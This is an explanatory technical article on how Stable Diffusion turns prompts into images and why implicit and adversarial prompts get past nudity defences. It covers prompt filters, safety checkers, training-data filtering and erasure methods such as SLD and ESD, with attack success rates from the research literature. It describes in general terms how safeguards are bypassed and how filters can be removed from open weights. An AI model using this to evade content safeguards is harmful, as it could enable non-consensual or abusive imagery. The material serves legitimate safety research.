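# Why implicit prompts get past concept erasure in Stable Diffusion

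## How a prompt becomes an image, and where a defence can act

Stable Diffusion is a family of text-to-image models, which are programs that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The first versions appeared in 2022. Their developers published the code and the weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model produces, so anyone with a suitable computer can run the models. The models learned from billions of captioned pictures collected from the web. Some of those pictures were sexual, so the models can produce sexual images too.

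Concept erasure means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. For sexual content, many methods rely on embedding neutralisation, which makes the embedding of an unwanted word (the numbers that represent it inside the model) act like that of a harmless or empty prompt. A prompt that suggests the content without using the word may still produce it. How that happens depends on the way text influences the picture.

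### From words to pixels

Much of the research on erasure uses Stable Diffusion 1.4. The official repository, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, keeps the model's parts in separate folders: a tokeniser, a text encoder, a network called a U-Net, an autoencoder, a scheduler and a safety checker. An example of a harmless prompt is "a street in the rain".

The tokeniser cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The text encoder turns these numbers into a list of vectors called the text embedding. The encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Each vector in the text embedding also depends on the tokens before it, so the vector at "rain" contains some information about the preceding "street".

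Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained the text encoder jointly with the U-Net in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper from which Stable Diffusion grew. Stable Diffusion's developers instead kept the text encoder fixed, and their description of a sibling version, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-1*, lists a "fixed, pretrained text encoder". An erasure method that edits only the U-Net therefore leaves every prompt's text embedding unchanged, along with whatever CLIP learned about which words go with which pictures.

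The picture starts as random noise in a compressed form. Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, which has one network that compresses a picture and another, the decoder, that restores it. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, which is 48 times fewer numbers. This compressed picture is called the latent, written $z$, and working on it saves a great deal of computation.

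The U-Net takes a noisy latent and predicts the noise in it. During training, the developers add known noise $\epsilon$ to the latent of a captioned picture and adjust the weights $\theta$ to make this error small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $c$ is the text embedding of the caption, $t$ is the noise level, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the U-Net's prediction. Generation runs the process backwards, from pure noise at $t = T$ to a clean latent at $t = 0$. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeGen*, a paper that proposes a defence of the same name, give the basic step, which in the notation used here reads

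$$z_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(z_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\right) + \sigma_t n$$

The term in brackets subtracts a portion of the predicted noise. The numbers $\alpha_t$, fixed in advance, set how large that portion is at each step; $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_t$, and $\sigma_t n$ adds a little new random noise. The scheduler does this arithmetic. Users can choose schedulers with other formulas, but all of them use the U-Net's noise prediction. After the last step, the decoder turns $z_0$ into the pixels of an image showing a street in the rain.

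### Where the text meets the image

The U-Net receives the noise level as a vector added inside its residual blocks and the text through cross-attention, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026). *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) places these cross-attention layers at three resolutions, so the prompt influences both coarse layout and finer detail.

A cross-attention layer computes three matrices, called queries, keys and values:

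$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \qquad K = W_K\,c, \qquad V = W_V\,c$$

The queries come from the image: $\varphi(z_t)$ is the U-Net's current description of the half-finished picture, one vector per position. The keys and values come from the text embedding $c$. Each is a linear projection, which means a multiplication by a fixed matrix that training has set. The layer then combines them:

$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = MV$$

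The product $QK^\top$ contains a score for how well each image position matches each token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores from getting too large, and the softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to one. A position where the pavement is forming might give most of its weight to "rain" and some to "street". The U-Net then averages the tokens' value vectors using these weights and adds the result to its description of the position.

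The layer receives the prompt as vectors, not words. Because the projections are linear, two prompts with similar text embeddings get similar keys and values, even if their wording differs.

Self-attention uses the same formula with one difference: the queries, keys and values all come from the image.

$$Q = W'_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \qquad K = W'_K\,\varphi(z_t), \qquad V = W'_V\,\varphi(z_t)$$

In a self-attention layer, every position can draw on every other position, which helps keep the wet shine on the road consistent with the shine on the cars. The layer does not use the text embedding $c$ directly, but $c$ still has an indirect effect because the image features that reach the layer have usually passed through cross-attention already.

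*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) illustrates the difference between cross-attention and self-attention by mapping how much each contributed to each part of two similar pictures of a car, generated from different prompts. Cross-attention contributed to the car when the prompt contained the word "car". Self-attention contributed to the car's features whether or not the word was there. The maps come from one block of the U-Net and a single pair of pictures, so they are only an illustration. They do fit the formulas, though, and they show in a harmless case that the model can draw a thing the prompt never names, which is what makes erasure hard.

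### How guidance amplifies the prompt

A U-Net that simply followed the formulas above would often produce pictures only loosely related to the prompt. Stable Diffusion strengthens the connection with classifier-free guidance. At each step the U-Net makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without any text (in practice, with an empty prompt), and the program combines them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + s\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right)$$

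The first term is the text-free prediction, which leads towards a plausible picture with no specified subject. The bracket is the difference that the prompt makes, and the guidance scale $s$ multiplies it. At $s = 1$ the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and larger values move the result further in the same direction. Li and colleagues give 7.5 as the typical setting. If the text-free prediction for some cell of the latent is 0.20 and the prediction for the rain prompt is 0.24, the guided value is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04, or 0.50.

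Embedding neutralisation aims to make the prediction for an unwanted word equal to the text-free prediction. If it succeeds, the bracket is zero, and no guidance scale can bring the word's meaning back. But if a different wording still shifts the prediction even modestly towards the unwanted content, guidance multiplies that shift by 7.5 at every step.

### Five places to intervene

The pipeline offers five points at which a developer can try to prevent an image.

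| Place | What the defence changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which pictures the model learns from | Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers filtered out explicit pictures before training |
| Prompt | Whether the text reaches the model | A filter that rejects prompts it classifies as sexual |
| Text pathway | How the text embedding forms, or how it acts through cross-attention and guidance | Edits to the cross-attention weights |
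| Image pathway | The layers that work without direct use of the text | SafeGen, which edits self-attention |
| Finished image | Whether the user receives the picture | The safety checker supplied with version 1.4 |

Li and colleagues distinguish external defences, which are filters that leave the model unchanged, from internal defences, which change how the model works. They describe earlier internal defences as text-dependent because developers must specify in advance which words or concepts to suppress. Their own method targets the image pathway because there are too many phrases with a sexual connotation to list.

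The two pathways are harder to separate in practice than in the table. Gandikota and colleagues call the cross-attention weights a "gateway to the prompt" and recommend editing them when the target is a named artist's style. For nudity they recommend editing the other layers, because a picture can contain nudity that the prompt does not mention. They had therefore recognised the problem of implicit prompts in 2023. But their training procedure still uses a short text description of the concept to set the direction of the edit, even when the edit is outside cross-attention.

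### Explicit, implicit and adversarial prompts

Suppose a developer has erased rain from the model. An explicit prompt names the unwanted content, as in "a street in the rain". An implicit prompt suggests the content without naming it, whether or not the writer intends to, as in "commuters under open umbrellas, headlights shining in the puddles". Pictures with captions like the second tend to show rain, so a model trained on captioned pictures will probably draw it.

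An adversarial prompt is one that somebody wrote or searched for in order to get past a defence. The term describes a prompt's purpose, while "explicit" and "implicit" describe its wording, so the classes overlap. The umbrella sentence is only implicit when a novelist types it to illustrate a chapter, but it is also adversarial when someone types it after finding that "rain" no longer works. A prompt that names rain openly and adds text meant to defeat the defence is both explicit and adversarial. An automated search may also find a string of characters that means nothing to a human reader but still produces a wet street. Such a string is adversarial but neither explicit nor implicit in any ordinary sense.

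Papers draw these distinctions differently. Li and colleagues group three test sets as adversarial: prompts that people had shared on a public website, 400 prompts from an automated search, and 56,000 captions that a model generated from real pictures. Only the 400 are adversarial in the sense used here. Nobody wrote the captions to defeat a defence, and most people who share prompts online presumably just wanted a picture. The distinction matters because a defence that fails on prompts found by automated search may still serve ordinary users well, whereas one that fails on everyday implicit prompts will show sexual images to people who never asked for them.

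The prompts from the public website belong to I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a public set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, often without using explicit words. "Inappropriate" here covers violence and other subjects as well as sex. Researchers usually score the results with a nudity detector, a program that marks exposed body parts in an image, though it makes some errors. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts for which the defended model still produces the unwanted content.

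That rate depends heavily on which prompts are tested. Gandikota and colleagues ran I2P on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with no defence, and their detector found exposed body parts in 796 images, so at most about 17% of the prompts produced detected nudity. A defended model that scored 10% on all of I2P would therefore have removed less than half of the detected nudity. The same score would be a large improvement if the test used only prompts that always produce nudity in the original model.

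### Who is typing, and what they can change

A user who reaches a model through a website or an app controls only the prompt, so all five kinds of defence stay in place. But someone who has the weights can run the code themselves. Prompt filters and the safety checker are separate programs, and Gandikota and colleagues and Li and colleagues both observe that a person running the code can remove them. That person can also train the model further, perhaps until an erased concept returns.

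Internal defences attracted interest partly because they still work after a user removes the filters. Gandikota and colleagues claimed that users could not easily circumvent erasure even with access to the weights. A year later Li and colleagues reported that adversarial prompts could make models with this kind of defence produce sexual images, and typing a prompt requires no access to the weights. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 is also public, so a person who wants sexual images can use it instead of attacking an edited copy. Erasure can therefore protect people only where a provider hosts or distributes the edited model in place of the original.

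### What is at stake

The most serious uses of these models are to make sexual images of real people without their consent and sexual abuse images of children. Li and colleagues cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works against child sexual abuse imagery online, which found that people had used AI to create thousands of such images and shared them on the dark web. In 2026 the EU agreed to ban AI nudifier apps after worldwide outrage over non-consensual nudes that users had made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026).

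*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to the AI Act, which apply from 2 December 2026. The first covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a right to produce it, for instance in criminal investigations or in testing whether a system complies.

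These rules ban a provider from placing a system on the market if its intended purpose is to produce such material. They also ban this if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Being able to produce the material is not enough on its own for a ban. A person or firm using a system breaks the rules only if they use it for the purpose of making the material, so generating an image by accident is not a breach.

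A user who retrains the model has plausibly made a significant technical modification, but one who only types a different sentence plainly has not. A provider who relies on erasure therefore has reason to care about implicit prompts in particular. Under the regulation's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, allowing for foreseeable circumvention. The recitals give a non-exhaustive list of examples, which includes data cleaning, prompt guardrails and content filters but not editing a model's weights.

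The law also covers less than most erasure research tries to remove. Its ban on non-consensual imagery does not apply to nude pictures that depict no identifiable person, or to many non-realistic artistic nudes. Erasure methods usually try to remove all nudity, and nudity detectors count every exposed body alike, so a provider cannot determine directly from an attack success rate whether a system complies with the law.

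## Filters on prompts, training data and finished images

A keyword list is the simplest filter a provider can put in front of a model. The program compares each word of the prompt with the list and does not run the model if it finds a match. This takes almost no compute and blocks any prompt that contains a listed sexual term.

A keyword filter rejects some harmless prompts because words on its list can have more than one meaning. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a more elaborate filter, cites a caption about bridesmaids' dresses in "nude tones", which a list containing "nude" would reject.

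Implicit prompts get past the list because no single word in them is objectionable. A list meant to block rain would need "umbrellas" or "puddles" to catch the earlier sentence about commuters under umbrellas and headlights in the puddles, and it would then also reject beach umbrellas and puddles of paint. Listing combinations of words hardly helps, because 1,000 ordinary words form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, nearly all of them harmless. Some implications also depend on facts outside the prompt. An adult-film performer's name suggests sexual content only because of the films that person has made, and new names keep appearing.

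*AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a check for sensitive words withstands deliberate attacks. The check was the only protection on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the test used 100 plainly unsafe prompts. After an automated attack reworded the prompts, human judges put the attack success rate at 46%. A second attack, which used a copy of the text encoder, reached 75%.

### Classifiers that read the prompt

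A classifier trained on prompts labelled safe or unsafe can replace the list. It scores the whole prompt, and the provider chooses the threshold above which to refuse. Because the score depends on all the words, the classifier can learn that "nude" is harmless next to "bridesmaids", and it can flag wordings that nobody thought to list.

Most of these classifiers were trained to assess text, though, and an inoffensive sentence can still produce a sexual picture. Wang and colleagues suggest this is probably why general moderation tools did badly on I2P in their comparison. The table shows the share of prompts that some of the detectors flagged. The researchers divided I2P into milder and harsher prompts. The explicit set contains 200 sexual and bloody prompts, and the harmless set contains captions of everyday photographs from the COCO dataset.

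| Detector | What it reads | Milder I2P | Harsher I2P | Explicit | Harmless (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | Prompt | 2.4% | 6.0% | 68.0% | 0.10% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Prompt | 11.8% | 21.6% | 83.0% | 1.18% |
| AWS Comprehend | Prompt | 14.6% | 23.0% | 79.0% | 7.30% |
| NSFW-text-classifier | Prompt | 49.3% | 58.4% | 97.0% | 35.34% |
| Latent Guard | Text embedding | 24.5% | 35.8% | 36.0% | 14.03% |
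| GuardT2I | Text embedding | 59.3% | 61.6% | 81.0% | 7.79% |
| AEIOU | Inside the text encoder | 96.5% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 0.85% |

Every detector that reads only the prompt did far better on the explicit set than on I2P. The threshold explains part of the low scores. OpenAI's tool caught 30% of all the unsafe prompts in the test with almost no false alarms, and would have caught 50% with a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. NSFW-text-classifier, an open-source program, caught about half of I2P but also flagged more than a third of the harmless captions. A service that used it to screen 10,000 prompts, 1% of them unsafe, would reject about 3,500 harmless ones.

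I2P is also not well suited to testing filters, because the comparison treats every I2P prompt as unsafe, but many of them produce an acceptable picture. *InGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, reports that only 3% to 16% of the images that five newer models generated from I2P's sexual prompts were pornographic, depending on the model. Letting such a prompt through therefore often does no harm, and a filter that flags nearly all of I2P refuses many requests that would have produced acceptable images.

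### Classifiers that read the text encoder

AEIOU uses the text encoder that the image model already contains. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this encoder has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are small units that pass information from some tokens to others. Wang and colleagues look at what each head contributes at the end-of-text token, which closes the prompt. In this encoder, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the end-of-text token's vector can reflect the complete prompt.

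Let $a^{l,h}$ be the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$. The researchers run a set of harmless and a set of unsafe prompts through the encoder and calculate, for each head, the direction that best separates them:

$$u^{l,h} = S^{-1}\left(\mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}\right)$$

The two $\mu$ are the average contributions for each set, and $S$ measures how much prompts vary within a set. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of differences that occur among harmless prompts anyway. For a new prompt $p$, the program measures how far each head's contribution points in this direction and averages over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

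$$\text{Score}(p) = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h}\frac{\langle a^{l,h}, u^{l,h}\rangle}{\lVert u^{l,h}\rVert}$$

The filter refuses a prompt if its score is above a threshold close to zero. The calculation takes less than a millisecond. Wang and colleagues use the separate heads because the encoder's final output mixes everything together, so two sentences about a woman on a beach end up close to each other even if one has an added word for nudity. Some heads clearly separate sexual prompts from harmless ones, and others do the same for violent prompts.

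In the hypothetical service above, AEIOU would stop about 98 of the 100 unsafe prompts and 84 of the 9,900 harmless ones. It would probably do worse on real traffic. The researchers had removed every caption with a sensitive word from the harmless set, so the "nude tones" kind of mistake could not occur in their test. They also drew their 2,000 training prompts at random from the same collections as the test prompts. A detector could separate these collections partly by style, because people wrote the I2P prompts for image generators, while the COCO captions are plain descriptions of photographs.

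An attacker who knows how the detector works can search for prompts that keep its score low. Human judges put the attack success rate of such a search against AEIOU at 28%. After Wang and colleagues added 25 of the successful prompts to the training data with extra weight, the rate fell to 6%.

Qi and colleagues disagree that a filter needs to look inside the encoder. Their filter passes only the final vector at the end-of-text token to a small neural network, which they trained on about 80% of 19,860 prompts. For prompts that replace explicit terms with euphemism or implication, they report attack success rates between 1.34% and 5.48%, including on kinds of attack absent from training. The rates for commercial moderation services ranged from 2.06% to 99.16%. The final vector evidently contains enough information for a trained network to use, even if a plot of it looks muddled. Latent Guard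 and GuardT2I also use the encoder's output but did much worse on I2P in the other comparison, so the choice of training prompts may matter more than the choice of layer.

Qi and colleagues also measured how far apart groups of prompts lie in the space of final vectors, using a statistic that is 0 for identical groups. Compared with harmless prompts, prompts with strings of meaningless symbols scored 0.993, and prompts with substituted vocabulary scored 0.496. The encoder places ordinary sentences with a sexual implication much closer to harmless prompts than it places gibberish that works as an attack.

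### What happens after a false alarm

When SafeGuider flags a prompt, it searches for words to drop until the score is safe and the meaning is still close to the original, then generates an image rather than refusing. Qi and colleagues report that all harmless prompts produced an image, but this design would produce one even after a false alarm, so we can't infer much from this result about how often the classifier is wrong. *CGCE* (2025) describes a defence that adjusts the text embedding of a flagged prompt. Its classifier wrongly flagged 2,154 harmless COCO captions, but the paper reports that the adjustments were so small that the images still matched the captions.

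Newer test sets include harmless prompts that are difficult to classify. OVERT, which is used in the *SafeEditor* (2025) experiments, has 4,600 harmless prompts that look harmful and 1,785 harmful ones. For *InGuard*, the Alibaba team made 10,000 prompts by having a model describe real pictures, and included borderline harmless ones. Their classifier averages the vectors of the text embedding and grades each prompt as unsafe, risky or benign. The system blocks unsafe prompts, edits the embeddings of risky ones and lets benign ones through, with a further check during generation. Across the five newer models, 97.9% to 98.8% of results were safe, and the system interfered with 57.5% to 73.5% fewer harmless requests than a conventional pair of prompt and image filters.

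These figures are among the most relevant recent ones because the test prompts describe scenes and the harmless prompts are hard to classify. They still call for some caution because the team trained the classifier on prompts made the same way as the test prompts, the safety rate also covers gore and five cartoon characters, and none of the five models is a version of Stable Diffusion.

### The image safety checker

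A filter on the finished image has an advantage with implicit prompts, since nudity in a picture is visible however the user asked for it. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) was an open project in which people looked for prompts that lead image models to produce harmful pictures. On 805 failures from the project that involved sexual content, text classifiers caught 21.4% of what they should have flagged and image classifiers caught 99.5%.

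The checker that came with Stable Diffusion is cruder than that. According to *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), it flags an image whose CLIP vector is close to any of 17 fixed concepts. With $v$ for the image's vector, $k_i$ for a concept's vector and $\tau_i$ for its threshold, it blocks the image if

$$\frac{v \cdot k_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert k_i\rVert} > \tau_i \quad \text{for at least one } i \text{ from 1 to 17.}$$

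When the safety checker flags an image, the user receives a black picture instead. An explicit image gets through if it falls just short of all 17 thresholds, for instance because of an unusual style or composition. In the Nibbler project, the checker flagged only 40% of the images that people had marked unsafe, though some of those images showed violence or stereotypes, which the checker does not target.

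Li and colleagues tested the checker only on sexual content. They counted exposed body parts with a nudity detector, and the checker removed between 71.2% and 74.7% of them across four sets of prompts. It did about as well on I2P's sexual prompts as on those from an automated search, which makes sense because it does not use the prompt.

The same researchers also asked each of 82 adults, aged 21 to 47, to count how many of 100 images still looked sexually explicit. Stable Diffusion had generated the images from adversarial prompts, in the paper's broad sense of the term, with the checker switched on. The paper's introduction gives 23.8% as the miss rate of safety filters in the user study, and the detailed account gives 22.35% for the image checker. Either figure is strictly a miss rate only if all 100 images would have been explicit without the checker. Participants also used their own idea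 of what counts as explicit.

In a separate test with 1,500 images from harmless prompts, participants found very few that the checker had wrongly blocked. Li and colleagues think its designers accepted more misses in return for fewer false alarms. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) reports both kinds of error. The checker let explicit pictures through and blacked out images generated for the term "System Clock". In total, it blocked 4,620 images, or 1.76%.

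Checking the finished image also wastes the computation spent on any image that is blocked. InGuard runs another check during generation. It estimates the clean latent from the model's current prediction and stops if the estimate looks unsafe. This saved 50% to 55.6% of the denoising steps for the requests it stopped.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can also run a detector over the training pictures, discard those that score as explicit, and train a new model on the rest. In principle this works against implicit prompts too, because a model trained without pictures of naked bodies should have trouble generating them, whatever words a user chooses.

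Stable Diffusion 2.0 is the best-known attempt to filter training data. Gandikota and colleagues ran the same I2P test on it, and the number of images with exposed body parts fell 48%, from 796 for version 1.4 to 417. They note that the detector raises more false alarms for male genitalia than for other body parts, so the exact counts are less certain than the decrease. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) reports that version 2.1, whose developers filtered less strictly, also produces fewer sexual images than version 1.5, but still some.

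Li and colleagues blame explicit pictures that the filter missed. Even a good filter misses many at this scale. If it caught 99% of ten million explicit pictures, for example, 100,000 would remain. A model might also piece together nudity from pictures that no filter would remove, such as beach photographs and classical paintings, though it is unclear from the counts whether this happened.

Filtering may not explain the whole fall from 796 to 417, because the version 2 models also use a different text encoder, which could change how they respond to an implicit prompt. Separating the causes would require more training runs, and Gandikota and colleagues say the filtered model took 150,000 GPU hours to train. They also mention user reports that the filtering may have made other images worse.

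### Hosted services and open weights

Users of a hosted service can't remove its filters on prompts and finished images, because all their requests pass through the provider's program, but a person who has the weights can run the model without them. The same is true of AEIOU and InGuard, which read numbers from inside the model but don't change its weights. The effects of training-data filtering stay with the model because the filtering shaped its weights. Concept erasure is meant to be just as permanent without requiring a new model to be trained from scratch. Gandikota and colleagues' method starts from the finished Stable Diffusion 1.4 and needs only 1,000 training steps.

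## How erasure methods neutralise a word inside the model

Erasure methods use what the model has already learned about the unwanted content. The difference between Stable Diffusion's prediction for the text "nudity" and its prediction without text shows how the word changes the image. Three methods from 2022 and 2023 counter this effect in different ways. One subtracts it while the model runs, another trains the model to reverse it, and the third rewrites the layers through which the word acts.

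In the formulas below, $\epsilon_0$ is the U-Net's prediction at a given denoising step without a text prompt, $\epsilon_p$ is its prediction for the user's prompt, and $\epsilon_S$ is its prediction for a text that describes the unwanted content.

### Safe Latent Diffusion: subtracting while the model runs

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the weights alone and changes the arithmetic of classifier-free guidance. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, wrote a list of 20 unwanted things, including nudity, blood, weapons and theft. The text encoder turns the whole list into one text embedding. At each step the U-Net makes three predictions instead of the usual two, and the program combines them:

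$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_0 + s\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_0 - \gamma), \qquad \gamma = \mu\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_0)$$

Without $\gamma$, this is ordinary guidance with scale $s$. The bracket in the second formula is the push that the list would give the picture, and $\mu$ sets how much of it to subtract. The program calculates $\mu$ separately for each number in the latent:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min\left(1,\; s_S\,|\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S|\right) & \text{if } \epsilon_p - \epsilon_S < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

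The threshold $\lambda$ is meant to confine the change to those numbers where the prompt is steering towards the list. The safety scale $s_S$ determines how quickly $\mu$ rises to its limit of 1. (The paper prints "max" where this formula has "min", but its text describes a factor that cannot exceed 1, so "max" must be a slip.)

Suppose the unwanted content is rain and the prompt is the earlier one about umbrellas and puddles. For one number in the latent, the model predicts 0.20 without text, 0.24 for the prompt and 0.30 for "rain". The prompt prediction minus the "rain" prediction is −0.06, which is below the threshold $\lambda = 0.025$, and with $s_S = 2000$ this makes $\mu$ equal to 1. So $\gamma$ is 0.10, and the guided value is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.04 − 0.10) = −0.25. Ordinary guidance would have given 0.50. If the prediction for "rain" had been 0.15, the difference would have been above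 the threshold and the guided value would have stayed at 0.50.

With a safety scale this large, $\mu$ reaches 1 as soon as the two predictions differ by 0.0005, so it works almost like a switch. The example prompt never mentions rain, but SLD compares predictions rather than words, so it can act on an implicit prompt if the prompt and the list push the picture in similar directions.

Two further parts control the timing. During a warm-up of $\delta$ steps, out of about 50 in total, the program calculates the correction but does not apply it, which gives the overall composition time to form. A momentum term $\nu$ then strengthens the correction wherever it keeps pointing the same way. With $k$ counting the steps from the start and $\nu_0 = 0$,

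$$\gamma_k = \mu\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_0) + s_m\,\nu_k, \qquad \nu_{k+1} = \beta_m\,\nu_k + (1-\beta_m)\,\gamma_k.$$

The constant $s_m$ sets how much the momentum counts, and $\beta_m$ sets how slowly it changes.

Schramowski and colleagues offer four settings. The weakest may leave the nudity in an oil painting. The medium one tends to put a figure in a bikini, and the two strongest in something more like a dress. The strongest, called Max, has no warm-up and a threshold of 1, so the condition on $\mu$ holds almost everywhere. If we leave out the momentum and take $\mu$ as 1 throughout, the formula shrinks to

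$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_0 + s\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S).$$

This is nearly the same as a negative prompt, a common technique that replaces $\epsilon_0$ with $\epsilon_S$ throughout the guidance formula. The researchers observed that the two often behave alike.

### How well SLD removed nudity

The same team built I2P to test SLD. They searched Lexica, a website that collects users' prompts and the resulting pictures, for 26 keywords and phrases, and took up to 250 prompts for each. Lexica compares search terms with the pictures rather than with the wording of the prompts, which explains why so many I2P prompts are implicit. An automatic toxicity scorer flagged only 1.5% of the I2P prompts.

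The researchers generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it. One was NudeNet, a nudity detector, which they set to count only exposed genitalia. The other was Q16, a classifier for a wide range of offensive content.

On I2P's sexual prompts, the classifiers flagged 35% of the original model's images. SLD lowered this to 23% on its weak setting, 14% on medium, 9% on strong and 6% on Max. A negative prompt lowered it to 12%. According to Schramowski and colleagues, the classifiers' false-alarm rate was about as high as the Max figures, so many of the images still flagged under Max may have been harmless.

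An average of this kind doesn't show how bad the worst prompts are. If someone tries 25 of the sexual prompts, the worst of them is estimated to produce inappropriate images 91% of the time without SLD, and still 36% of the time with Max. False alarms raise these figures too, but a user who keeps trying will evidently see more inappropriate images than the average suggests.

In a separate experiment, the team tested for unrequested nudity by generating 100 images for each of 50 countries from a short template with no sexual term. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, and for Japan more than 75% did. SLD's strong setting reduced these figures to 9.25% and 12.0%. Countries with a high share before SLD still tended to have a higher share afterwards (a correlation of 0.52), so SLD reduced the bias without removing it.

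Schramowski and colleagues also ran I2P on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered images. The classifiers flagged 29% of the images it generated from sexual prompts, and 5% with SLD at Max added. The drop from 35% to 29% is much smaller than the 48% fall in images with exposed body parts that Gandikota and colleagues found between the same two models. Q16 also flags images without nudity, which probably explains some of the difference.

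SLD had a modest effect on utility. FID, a common measure of image quality, compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and a lower score is better. It rose from 14.43 to 18.76 at the Max setting. In a study with paid online participants, though, more than 60% of the judgements rated the SLD image as good as the original or better. The third prediction also increases the U-Net's computation at each step by about half.

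SLD can only steer away from content that the model recognises, so its developers advised against removing all inappropriate pictures from the training data, which the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 tried to do. Because the correction is code outside the weights, a person running the model can leave it out.

### ESD: training the model on negative guidance

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) builds a similar subtraction into the weights. Gandikota and colleagues start from two copies of the model. One copy keeps the original weights $\theta^*$, and the other has weights $\theta$ that training will change. If $c_e$ is the text embedding of the concept to erase, they want the edited model to generate a picture $x$ with probability

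$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c_e \mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the original model generates $x$. The denominator contains the probability that $c_e$ describes $x$, and the exponent $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. If $c_e$ is "rain", the division makes a picture of a wet street less likely, because the word describes it well, and a picture of a desert more likely by comparison.

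To turn this into a training target, the researchers replace $P(c_e \mid x)$ with $P(x \mid c_e)P(c_e)/P(x)$, which is Bayes' rule. They then take the logarithm and its gradient, the direction in which a picture would have to change to become more probable:

$$\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\left(\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c_e) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\right)$$

A diffusion model's noise prediction is an estimate of such a gradient, apart from a scaling factor. Each gradient can therefore give way to a prediction by the original model:

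$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_e, t) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c_e, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\right]$$

The arrow means training moves the left side towards the right side. In each training step, the copy under training partly denoises random noise with "nudity" as its prompt. The frozen copy predicts the noise in the result, once with the word and once without any text. The program combines the two predictions into the target and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the squared error. The developer supplies only the word, because the model generates its own training examples.

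In the running example, the original model predicts 0.20 without text and, we now assume, 0.24 for "rain". With $\eta = 1$, the target is 0.20 − 0.04, or 0.16. If training succeeds and leaves the text-free prediction unchanged, a user who types "rain" gets a guided value of 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.16 − 0.20), or −0.10, where the original model would have given 0.50. ESD thus goes beyond strict embedding neutralisation, which would leave the word with no effect on the picture, and makes the word push the picture away from rain. A larger $\eta$ strengthens this push, so with $\eta = 3$ the guided value is −0.70.

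### ESD-x and ESD-u

Gandikota and colleagues describe two variants that share a training target but change different weights. Neither changes the text encoder. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers of the U-Net, while ESD-u changes only the other U-Net layers, including self-attention.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* recommends ESD-x for erasing artists' styles and ESD-u for erasing nudity. In its experiments, erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-x changed other artists' styles very little, while ESD-u also removed some of his features from those styles. For nudity, this broader effect is intended.

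The researchers based this choice on the attention maps of the two car pictures, but their own comparison on I2P is better evidence for it. They used the same two classifiers as the SLD team, and the table gives the share of images from the sexual prompts that were flagged.

| Model | What changes | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Nothing | 35% |
| ESD-x, $\eta = 3$ | Cross-attention layers | 23% |
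| ESD-u, $\eta = 1$ | All other U-Net layers | 16% |
| ESD-u, $\eta = 3$ | All other U-Net layers | 12% |
| ESD-u, $\eta = 10$ | All other U-Net layers | 8% |
| SLD, medium | Guidance only | 14% |
| SLD, Max | Guidance only | 6% |

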